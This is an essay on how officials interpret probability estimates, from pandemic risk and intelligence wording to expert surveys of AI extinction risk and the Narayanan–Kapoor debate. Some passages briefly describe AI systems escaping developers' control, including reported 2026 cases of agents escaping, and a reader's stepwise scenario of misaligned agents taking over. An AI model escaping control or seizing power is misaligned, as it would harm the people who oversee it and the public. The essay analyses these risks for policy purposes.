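The formula assumes that the chance of a pandemic is the same every year, however long ago the last one was. Many people assume otherwise. On the day the CDC identified the Fort Dix virus, the influenza specialist Edwin Kilbourne argued in the New York Times that pandemics came every eleven years, so one was due around 1979. CIDRAP's *A severe pandemic is not overdue* calls this the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a roulette number becomes more likely because it hasn't come up for a while. By the British count, the next pandemic came in 2009, thirty years after Kilbourne's date.

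Marani and colleagues suggested that the yearly chance of a pandemic could as much as triple in the coming decades, as environmental change brings people into contact with more animal diseases. A count of past pandemics would not show such an increase until well after it had begun.

The table also makes the estimates look more precise than they are. Three pandemics in a century give a best estimate of 3% a year, but with so few events the usual 95% range runs from about 0.6% to nearly 9%. The estimate also depends on the definition, and falls to 1% if officials count only pandemics as deadly as that of 1918.

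### Did the probabilities move budgets?

Supporters of pandemic preparedness have used estimates of the yearly chance of a pandemic to argue for more spending. In 2021 the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, cited estimates that a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 has a 2.5–3.3% chance of happening each year, or 47–57% over 25 years. The same year, a panel advising the G20 governments asked for at least $15 billion a year in new international funding. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, opened in 2022 and raised about $2 billion in its first phase.

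The money was a small part of what the panel had asked for, and it came after Covid-19 had killed millions of people. The pandemic is therefore a more likely cause of the fund's creation than the estimates.

The earlier cases give little reason to think that a probability estimate is enough to secure funding. Congress voted the $135 million for swine flu within about three weeks of Ford's request, even though his advisers were calling the probability unknown. In Britain, ministers had an official estimate of 3% a year, but according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry the health department had no permanent organisation for responding to large-scale health emergencies until October 2021. Vivid memories of 1918 may have mattered more than any percentage in Washington, where several officials had heard family stories about the pandemic.

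### Past outbreaks to count

Britain's estimate of a 3% yearly pandemic risk began with a count of past outbreaks, so a reader who doubts it can dispute which outbreaks belong in the count or whether the past is a good guide. ESPAI's median AI risk estimate of 5% is based on opinion, and would still be if converted into a yearly risk. No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, but advanced systems have existed for only a few years, so that record is compatible with almost every estimate.

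A count of past pandemics gives the long-run rate but helps less in judging a new threat. The CDC's advisers knew the history of influenza, yet their private estimates of pandemic risk in 1976 ranged from 2% to 20%. That tenfold range is about as wide as the gap between superforecasters' and AI specialists' 2022 estimates of extinction risk. The advisers could see within one winter whether the virus had spread, while AI forecasts about 2100 will go untested for decades.

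It would also help to split AI risk into separate estimates, as with a pandemic's spread and severity. An official could ask how likely an AI system is to escape its developers' control, and then how likely such an escape is to become a catastrophe. Incidents and experiments can inform the first estimate, even though nobody has seen such a catastrophe. ESPAI's questions about extinction combine the two.

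Some estimates of AI risk, such as those Max Tegmark and David Krueger gave Senator Sanders, assume no regulation, just as Ferguson's projection of 510,000 deaths in Great Britain assumed no control measures. If governments regulate AI and no disaster follows, critics will probably say that the warnings were wrong, as they did of Ferguson's. Covid-19 researchers could at least check how fast the virus spread and how many infected people died. Officials should ask AI forecasters for the steps behind their estimates, because they can't check a final percentage on its own.

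In Britain's experience with SARS, experts declined to estimate how bad a new infection could be, and officials assumed 200 deaths instead. This is a warning about missing estimates as well as low ones. AI, for example, has no score in the National Risk Register.

Officials can apply Alexander's question from 1976 to AI policy even without a record of past disasters, by deciding in advance which incidents or test results would make them tighten a rule and which would let them relax it.

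## How do officials read probabilities when researchers test them?

In 1976 the CDC's advisers kept their estimates of 2–20% to themselves, so nobody knows how Ford or Mathews would have interpreted them. Historical cases are a poor guide to how officials read probabilities, because officials also react to elections, budgets and headlines. Researchers have given colonels, intelligence staff and managers of government programmes the same problem with the probability written in different ways, and compared their decisions. The results help to explain why officials act on one middle figure, read their own meaning into a vague word, or choose the estimate that suits them.

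### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The answer jolted the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

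Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds of an attack they had meant. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80, the highest was 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between. They had all agreed on the sentence but not on whether an attack was likely. This troubled Kent more than the chairman's confusion, because the wording of the 28 estimates the office had already issued might have covered similar disagreements.

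Kent's story shows how a vague word can mislead its writers as well as its readers, but it is one man's recollection, published 13 years later, of informal conversations. Wark surveyed the intelligence agencies more systematically in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. He found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table of five grades, from "almost certain" (about 93%) through "probable" (75%), "chances about even" (50%) and "probably not" (30%) to "almost certainly not" (7%). They reserved "possible", with no adjective in front of it, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought that a writer could convey only a general sense of the odds. Kent conceded that many readers were poets too, and would miss a careful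 writer's exact meaning. He also saw a problem with his own table, because "improbable" makes a 30% chance of something grave sound negligible when it matters a great deal.

He gave up trying to get the table into every estimate, though American and British intelligence agencies later adopted similar lists. Budescu's tests showed how often readers misjudge the IPCC's list, and the intelligence lists have a similar weakness. Ho and colleagues found that people understood lists based on ordinary usage better than those of the US National Intelligence Council and the UK's Defence Intelligence.

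Kent's readers also demanded estimates that nobody could make. If analysts refused, he writes, officials would ask, "Why can't you; what are you paid for, anyway?" Once, analysts had to produce tables showing how a country might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons it had not yet built. They overprinted the tables in red with a warning not to use them without the accompanying cautions, in case someone separated the two.

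### The president's coin flip

In the spring of 2011, Barack Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reconstructs the discussion from published accounts. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance that he was there at 95%, and Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director of intelligence, said 60%. Most people said about 80%, but some went as low as 40% or 30%. Obama found the numbers confusing, complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

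Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that he should have arrived at a higher figure. Suppose one urn contains 40% red marbles and another 80%. If someone picks an urn at random and draws a marble, the chance that it is red is 60%, the average of the two. By the same reasoning, someone who finds estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95% equally credible should put the probability at 69%.

The estimates were probably not equally credible. The lowest came from a "Red Team" whose job was to argue against the evidence, so Friedman and Zeckhauser would have given it less weight. The team leader may have known the evidence best, or may have become too attached to his own theory. Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to weigh the estimates themselves, because a president often doesn't know the people advising him. In a 2014 KUNC interview, *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words*,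 Friedman said that by treating the odds as 50-50, Obama had implicitly given the most weight to the least credible estimates.

A weighted average still leaves out how firm the estimate is. The usual labels of low, medium and high confidence don't help much, since analysts and decision makers often struggle to define the word, as Friedman and Zeckhauser note in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2017). In their 2014 article they propose telling the decision maker how far the estimate might move if analysts had more time. They imagine two briefings that both put the chance at 70%:

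- Analysts have exhausted their sources, and in a month's time they expect to be at 60, 70 or 80%.
- Analysts have a 35% chance of confirming within a month that bin Laden is there, a 15% chance of ruling it out, and a 50% chance of learning nothing new.

A president has much more reason to wait after the second briefing, although the probability is the same.

Averaging also goes wrong when experts know different things. In another of their examples, two analysts start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. Their average is 35%, but anyone who knew both facts should be more worried than either analyst. If the two clues are independent, the first multiplies the odds of an attack by about 8 and the second by about 13. Together they raise the odds from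 1 to 19, or 5%, to a probability of about 84%. Morell said everyone in the Abbottabad debate had seen the same intelligence, so averaging was reasonable there. ESPAI's respondents work in different areas of AI and never pooled what they knew, so their mean and median may not reflect everything the group knows.

The economist John Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, disputes that Obama ever settled on 50/50. In his view, the president accepted that he did not know whether bin Laden was in the compound and decided on that basis. Friedman and Zeckhauser themselves note that people often default to 50/50 when a question is complicated. The raid's success doesn't show which account is right.

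The episode suggests that officials who are given all the estimates may still rely on one middle number. Obama had the full range, but by Friedman and Zeckhauser's account he settled on 50%, the middle of the probability scale and well below the middle of the estimates. An official who did the same with extinction risk would settle on a number ten times ESPAI's median.

### Do numbers make officials reckless?

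Many intelligence agencies avoid percentages because they fear that decision makers will mistake a guess for a measurement. But General Gray, who helped plan the Bay of Pigs invasion, was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures instead of the phrase "a fair chance", according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman et al., 2018).

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested the fear on 407 students at two American military colleges. Most were officers around the rank of colonel, and a quarter were civilians from the intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies. They read fictional proposals, such as a mission to rescue three hostages in Syria. Half read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected site, and that special forces were "very likely" to bring them out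 alive if they were there. The other half read 65% and 80% instead. Each person then rated their support for the mission, and for waiting for more information, on a seven-point scale.

At one college, 199 students judged only the hostage mission, and numbers made them clearly more cautious:

| Average rating | Probabilities in words | Probabilities in percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the mission | 5.33 | 4.52 |
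| Support for waiting | 3.14 | 4.11 |

At the other college, 208 students judged three proposals, and overall support was 0.1 points lower with percentages, a difference that could easily be chance. A parallel test on 1,458 members of the public found a drop of 0.45 points. Percentages did not increase overall support for acting in any of the groups, so the fear of false precision looks misplaced for readers like these.

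These results suggest that officials who hear "likely" may interpret the word however suits them, while those who see 65% notice the other 35%. But Friedman and colleagues don't know whether the caution came from more careful thought or from a dislike of basing decisions on numbers. Caution can also be wrong, since waiting would have been a mistake if the hostages were about to be moved. The students also knew that no lives depended on their answers.

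Writing numbers had a different effect from reading them. The 208 students and 1,561 members of the public estimated the chances of 35 statements about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some chose from seven phrases and others wrote percentages. Friedman and colleagues scored each answer by its squared distance from the truth, so giving 90% to a true statement scores 0.01 and giving 90% to a false one scores 0.81. Officials who wrote percentages scored 14% worse than those who used phrases, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. The gap was between 6% and 8% with other definitions of the phrases, and it disappeared among the better-scoring half of participants.

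This finding applies more to the experts who fill in surveys than to the officials who read them. It suggests that some of the zeros in ESPAI overstate how sure people were, though nobody has repeated the test with AI researchers. The problem may be easy to reduce. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested 1,894 national security officials and found them overconfident, but two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

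Outside the military, *Words or Numbers?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people again decided differently when they read words instead of numbers, but the difference arose for medium and high likelihoods. The probabilities in the hostage story were also mostly 50% or more. Neither experiment shows whether an official would respond differently to "5%" and "very unlikely".

### Ignoring the width, welcoming good news

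Estimates usually come with a range, and a reader should give a new estimate less weight when its range is wide. Suppose an official believes that a programme raises school enrolment by 2 percentage points, give or take 1 (her standard deviation), and a study finds 4 points. The rule for combining the two is to move towards the study by a fraction

*k* = (her variance) / (her variance + the study's variance),

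where the variance is the standard deviation squared. If the study's own margin is also 1, *k* is 1/2 and she should now believe 3 points. If its margin is 3, *k* is 1/10 and she should believe 2.2.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, measured *k* among 400 people recruited mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, meaning officials and mid-level staff in government agencies and ministries. The rest worked for aid organisations or did research. Participants spread probabilities over the possible effects of a cash-transfer or school-meals programme, then did so again after seeing two invented study results. Without telling participants, Vivalt and Coville randomly varied whether the results included one above or below the person's guess, and how wide the confidence intervals were.

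People moved their estimates further towards the results when the news was good. They also responded too little to the width of the intervals, though this effect was less certain and was statistically significant in only one of the three main analyses. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six typical studies, someone with both biases would expect an effect of 4.5 points, compared with 4.1 for an unbiased reader. The larger error is overconfidence, since the biased reader's 95% range would be 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

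Policymakers were no more biased than researchers, but they initially expected bigger benefits from the programmes and were more certain of them, even though they said they knew less about the programmes.

The width of the intervals did matter when real money was involved. Vivalt and Coville asked 308 of the participants to divide a small sum between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wide intervals for cash transfers gave them 8.4 percentage points less of the money and research 5.7 points more. Wide intervals did not weaken participants' response to a large effect.

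These findings help explain why officials concentrate on a survey's median and ignore the spread around it. The spread of answers in ESPAI isn't exactly comparable to a confidence interval, because it describes disagreement between people rather than uncertainty in a measurement. Vivalt and Coville found that participants judged precision better from sample sizes than from intervals, so a briefing could mention that only 162 people answered the 2022 question about losing control of AI. The sample size doesn't reveal non-response bias, though.

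A preference for good news may also explain why some officials welcome low estimates of AI risk, but it can't explain why Senator Sanders chose Hinton's 10 to 20%, a worrying estimate that helps the case for his bill. The evidence on whether policymakers simply choose what supports their side is more encouraging than the politics of AI might suggest. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes a study in which policymakers saw either strong evidence for a policy, from several large studies, or weak evidence, such as a local news story about one small programme. Strong evidence raised their support by about one point on a seven-point scale. However, the researchers chose the evidence each participant saw, whereas politicians choose their own.

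*What policymakers want* (2026) refers to earlier research suggesting that officials can care as much about local relevance and the expertise of the people who run a programme as about the rigour of the evidence. They may judge forecasts in a similar way, which would help explain why politicians cite Hinton more than the surveys.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Briefers often leave out the range because they expect readers to trust an uncertain number less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number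 and its source fell only a little. Trust fell mostly when the uncertainty was in words, such as a remark that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower, and less when it was a numerical range.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with Covid-19 statistics and 10,519 people in several countries. A numerical range slightly lowered trust in the figure, which is a sensible reaction to an uncertain number, and made no difference to trust in its source. AI Impacts drew the same lesson from the 2020 study, concluding that it is fine to express uncertainty to the public in numbers.

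Leaving out the range can do more damage later. In *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, Van der Bles told the Nuffield Foundation that estimates with major uncertainties "get reported as absolutes", and that people may resent it if they later feel misled. Ferguson's critics reacted similarly to his projection of 510,000 deaths.

All of these participants were members of the public, and officials may react differently. A minister who has to defend a decision in parliament might prefer one firm number even if she trusts the range. Most of the statistics tested were measurements with a known margin of error. A range as wide as 0.38% to 25% for human extinction might well lower trust in the people who produced it, and nobody seems to have tested a range like that.

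### Nobody has yet tested officials on AI risk

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published experiment in which researchers showed officials or legislators expert estimates of AI risk and measured the effect on their decisions. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, but these asked officials for their own opinions of AI and its regulation.

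The nearest thing to a before-and-after test is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which asked 89 people the same questions before and after a talk and discussion about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard University in March 2026. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. They were not officials, and people who choose to attend such a talk are probably more worried than most. They also heard an argument for an hour, whereas a minister usually sees one line in a briefing.

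A proper test would be simple to design. Researchers could randomly give each official one of four things: ESPAI's median alone, the median with the share who gave at least 10%, the words "very unlikely", or Hinton's 10 to 20% with his name attached. They could ask each official how likely a catastrophe is and how much of a fixed budget should go to preventing one. Comparing the groups would show whether officials use the spread, how they interpret the words, and whether they give more weight to a famous name than to a survey. Recruiting officials is possible too, since more than 95% of the students at the two military colleges responded to Friedman and colleagues' study.

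## Should estimates of AI extinction risk inform policy at all?

Testing how officials read estimates of AI extinction risk only makes sense if officials should be using them. The best-known case against using them is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published in 2024 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They object to governments restricting what people may do because of a number that nobody can justify. They don't mind people making such forecasts, and they think companies may find them helpful.

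### Past cases, theory and judgment

If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, we would ask for their evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think we should ask the same of people who forecast AI extinction. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a theory or her own judgment.

Statisticians call the past cases behind an estimate, such as an insurer's records of similar drivers, a reference class. Choosing the class takes some intuition, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only 20%. The choice is harder for political events. In 2015 a forecaster could have treated a Greek exit from the euro as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial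 revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The nearest equivalent for AI is research that assumes a human-level system would need about as much computation as a brain. Even if that assumption is right, it can't be used to estimate whether people would keep control of such a system.

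Estimates of extinction risk from AI rest on judgment, and judgments differ enormously. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the risk at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Some people inside the industry give much higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50%, with no time period, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

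Narayanan and Kapoor also read the reasons the tournament's forecasters wrote down. They found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as that an AI could cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold. They concluded that the forecasters had no special evidence to make their hunches better than other people's.

### Why a track record doesn't help

People who can't explain a hunch might still earn trust by being right about other things, but being good at calling elections doesn't show skill at predicting alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is just as far from anything forecasters have practised on. Rare events also cause a statistical problem.

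Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event. A second gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of the better Brier score, which uses the squared error. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more, it would take about a hundred million.

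The numbers are so large because the second forecaster's probability is off on only one question in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. If his floor is *e* and the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, he loses an average of about *e*²/4 per question on the logarithmic score. With a floor of 1%, that is 0.000025, while luck moves the score on a single question by about 0.3.

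This calculation assumes that the two people answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough. That is still far more than the tournament's 172, so nobody can tell from a normal track record whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks.

Underestimating a risk is easy to detect, because someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score. Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes it rational for an unsure forecaster to report the high end of her range. This part of their argument is less convincing because, as they acknowledge in a note, she gets the best expected score by reporting the mean of the probabilities she considers possible. If she is 75% sure that the risk is 0.01% and 25% sure that it is 4%, the mean is about 1%. That is a hundred times the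 figure she thinks most likely, but someone acting on her opinion should still use it, because a one-in-four chance of a 4% risk is a 1% risk.

### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high because of who produces them. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and they can easily imagine that change being terrible. Among AI safety researchers, they say, a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. Hobbyist forecasters also overlap with effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about human extinction. If the respondents share a bias, averaging their answers doesn't remove it.

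Self-selection can have a very large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at the Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gave a median estimate of about 50% before the talk, on a question adapted from ESPAI. The median among the AI researchers in ESPAI, who were not recruited at a talk about extinction, was 5%. The Harvard question also specified "unimpeded" AI development and was asked more than two years later, so self-selection may not explain the whole difference.

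AI researchers also have reasons to play down the danger, since their careers depend on the technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such optimism could push an extinction estimate in either direction. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons for underestimates because people use high estimates to justify restrictions.

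### What a government owes people who disagree

Their argument depends on the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". If a government stopped companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download, a start-up that depends on such models would bear the cost, and officials would owe it an explanation. Telling the start-up that the median specialist said 3% would give it no reasoning to examine or dispute.

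Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the numbers help officials think. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, about a thousand times higher than the figure Narayanan and Kapoor would call optimistic. They think experts and officials might as well use words, since experts base the numbers on vague fears and officials turn them back into vague fears.

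Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of AI extinction risk are too unreliable to inform policy. They recommend policies that work across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development. They accept forecasts of milestones such as benchmark results, because anyone can check them later. But they say officials should ignore surveys that only combine researchers' guesses, which would rule out the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI).

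### The case for giving a number anyway

Forecasters reply that people who avoid numbers still make claims about likelihood, but less clearly. When Narayanan and Kapoor write "negligible", a reader can't tell whether they mean one in a thousand or one in a billion.

Stating probabilities in advance also commits people to changing their minds consistently. Suppose a sceptic puts extinction at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happens, she can raise her estimate to at most one in 10,000, because an event she thought 1% likely can multiply it by no more than a hundred. A worried researcher who starts at 10% and thought the attack 80% likely should hardly change their estimate.

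Forecasts can also track rising danger. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% by 28 January 2022, when President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they already accept forecasts of events like wars, which have a reference class. Nuclear escalation is a harder case for them, because it has one wartime precedent, yet officials have to judge its likelihood in any crisis between nuclear powers. Defenders of forecasting think much of its value lies in identifying warning signs and showing who keeps being surprised by AI, and they don't want it to replace scenario planning.

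Katja Grace, answering critics of ESPAI for AI Impacts, argues that there is no alternative to guessing. Whether a government rushes a technology or regulates it, it is acting on a guess about how harmful the technology will be. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

Her other argument relies less on the survey. The survey shows that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction, contrary to what people often said. About 1,030 respondents in 2023 gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance, and that count stands whatever the non-respondents think. Grace and colleagues add that the wide spread of answers suggests there is no strong evidence, understood by all experts, that makes such an outcome certain or implausible. Grace calls the figures rough estimates and says they are often a better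 reason for urgent analysis than for acting on the exact numbers. Her position is therefore closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than it seems.

### Uncertainty in both directions

Several readers who commented on the essay in AI as Normal Technology pointed out that unreliable estimates give no more reason for reassurance than for alarm. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. This conclusion is also a judgment about probability, with no reference class or tested theory behind it. One reader asked why a policy must make sense if the risk is negligible but need not make sense if the risk is high.

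Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that they don't need an estimate of their own, because anyone who wants to restrict others has to prove the case for doing so. That argument supports their opposition to restrictions, but not their claim that restrictions would be dangerous, which they promised to defend in a later essay.

Another reader changed the alien example. Suppose we received reliable but vague news that aliens will land in 20 years. Past cases and theory would not let us predict what they would do, but preparing would obviously be worthwhile. The disagreement is then about whether powerful AI is more like the reliable news or the baseless 80% estimate.

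The same reader thought the chance of extinction by AI was perhaps one in 10,000, but also showed how a guess can be broken into steps:

| Step, assuming the steps before it | Reader's guess |
|---|---|
| Someone builds artificial general intelligence | 95% |
| People build powerful AI agents before it is easy to make them safe | 65% |
| The agents' goals turn out to be wrong | 20% |
| Such agents are able to take over | 50% |
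| No well-behaved AI stops them | 15% |
| All five together | 0.9% |

The product is about ninety times the reader's original estimate. The reader preferred the lower figure because apocalyptic predictions have a bad record. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that the calculation replaces one guess with five. But people can criticise its individual steps, which they can't do with a bare "one in 10,000". Another reader argued, for example, that many companies will build many systems, so one of them may fail even if any particular one is unlikely to.

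According to one comment, both sides face the problem that officials need to know how much a rule would reduce the risk, which is hard to estimate for AI. Climate scientists can compare emissions with and without a policy, but AI has no clear "no precautions" case, because companies also make their systems controllable in order to sell them. MIT's survey of AI risks partly addresses this by comparing current trends with reasonable precautions, but respondents still had to guess what each case would involve.

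### A proof that came early

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters can earn trust by predicting AI milestones, so both sides should care about that record. In the 2023 ESPAI, researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2050. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The journalist Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the 17 million lines of computer-checkable proof the next day.

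The survey by Grace and colleagues described a harder task, in which an AI receives a list of unsolved problems and solves one "without more input from humans". Yates' *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that he had found the proof "working with Claude". *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A strict judge would not count this proof as meeting the survey's description. Euronews' headline, *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026), gave AI all the credit, which would make the survey forecast look more clearly wrong than this proof shows it to be.

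Other forecasters answered questions that fit the proof better:

| Forecasters | Event | Forecast | Does the Riemann proof count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors, 2023 | AI can solve a famous open problem without human help | Even chance by 2050 | Not strictly |
| Expert panel, 2025 | AI substantially helps to solve a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030 | 20% | Yes |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | Another Millennium Prize problem solved by the end of the year | 10% | Yes |

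The panel's forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, as summarised by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Events with a 10% or 20% chance sometimes happen, so the proof's arrival does not by itself make either forecast wrong.

The 2023 forecast is still probably much too slow. In September 2026, OpenAI had already published a solution to another Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, and a month later it released 706 significant mathematical results. The survey also asked only when a leading laboratory *could* build such a system within a year. If the remaining obstacle is the need for a mathematician's guidance, that need seems very unlikely to last until 2050.

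### Most forecasts were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd also underestimated progress. He expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, but it reached 94% by September. He gave only a 7% chance to AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027.

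He also links to AI Impacts' paper on its December 2024 survey, so those results are public. The median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054, four years later than in the 2023 survey, despite another year of progress.

These misses are correlated. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent acceleration would last. It did, so anyone who predicted a slowdown would have missed on many benchmarks at once. Forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, though the forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 points too low.

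Superforecasters have also changed their views. In a survey that began in April 2026, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate by 2028, while the experts' median forecast was 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

### Why fast progress says little about extinction

Researchers who underestimated AI's progress did not necessarily underestimate its danger. ESPAI's general question about that danger had no deadline and asked respondents to assume that machines will outperform humans at every task. A researcher who was wrong by decades about when that will happen would therefore have no reason to change an answer of 5%.

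Other estimates depend on the speed of progress, but only up to a limit. Imagine a superforecaster who in 2022 gave a 40% chance that such machines would exist by 2100, and a 1% chance that they would cause extinction if they did. Her overall estimate was 0.4%, close to the group's median. If recent progress convinces her that the machines are certain to arrive by then, her estimate rises to 1%. To raise it further, she would have to become less confident that people could control them. Faster progress might be a reason for that, because it leaves less time to develop safeguards, but she couldn't work out how much to adjust from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

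The speed of AI progress matters most for estimates with short deadlines, such as Evan Hubinger's figure of over 10% within a decade. Someone could once dismiss that figure by arguing that powerful AI was 30 years away, but that objection is now much weaker. The estimate could still be wrong for other reasons.

People who think the proof is important disagree about what it means. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligent AI, called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. Williams suggests that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so models could settle the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Todd says most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on economic growth or employment by now.

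### How much justification is enough?

Narayanan, Kapoor and their critics agree that the estimates are rough and that forecasters should explain their reasoning, but they disagree about how much justification a government needs for a costly rule. Narayanan and Kapoor treat leaving companies alone as the default and restriction as an exercise of power that needs a strong defence, whereas Grace sees both choices as bets.

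Discoveries about forecasting cannot settle whether estimates of AI extinction risk should inform policy. Someone might accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about reference classes and still think that companies owe an explanation to the people they may be endangering. Those people can also reasonably reject the belief that the risk is negligible.

The EPA's endangerment finding on greenhouse gases shows that a government can justify a costly rule without a single overall probability of harm. A government that restricted AI in the same way would owe citizens evidence they could challenge in court rather than a percentage. The evidence it needs also depends on what the rule costs. A break-even probability, the probability of harm at which the rule's expected benefits equal its costs, can help officials judge how much evidence is enough.

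Narayanan and Kapoor say that their objection to the estimates is empirical and could in theory change. The best reason to change it would be a method like the one used for asteroids. If researchers recorded enough small losses of control over AI, they might learn how quickly such incidents become rarer as they become more severe. The cases in 2026 when AI agents escaped their developers' control are the start of such a record. But unlike asteroids, AI systems change after each incident, because companies fix them and then build more powerful ones, so small incidents may be a poor guide to large ones.

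More impressive mathematics would probably not change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They also say that readers who came to agree with them out of disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 may have misunderstood the argument.

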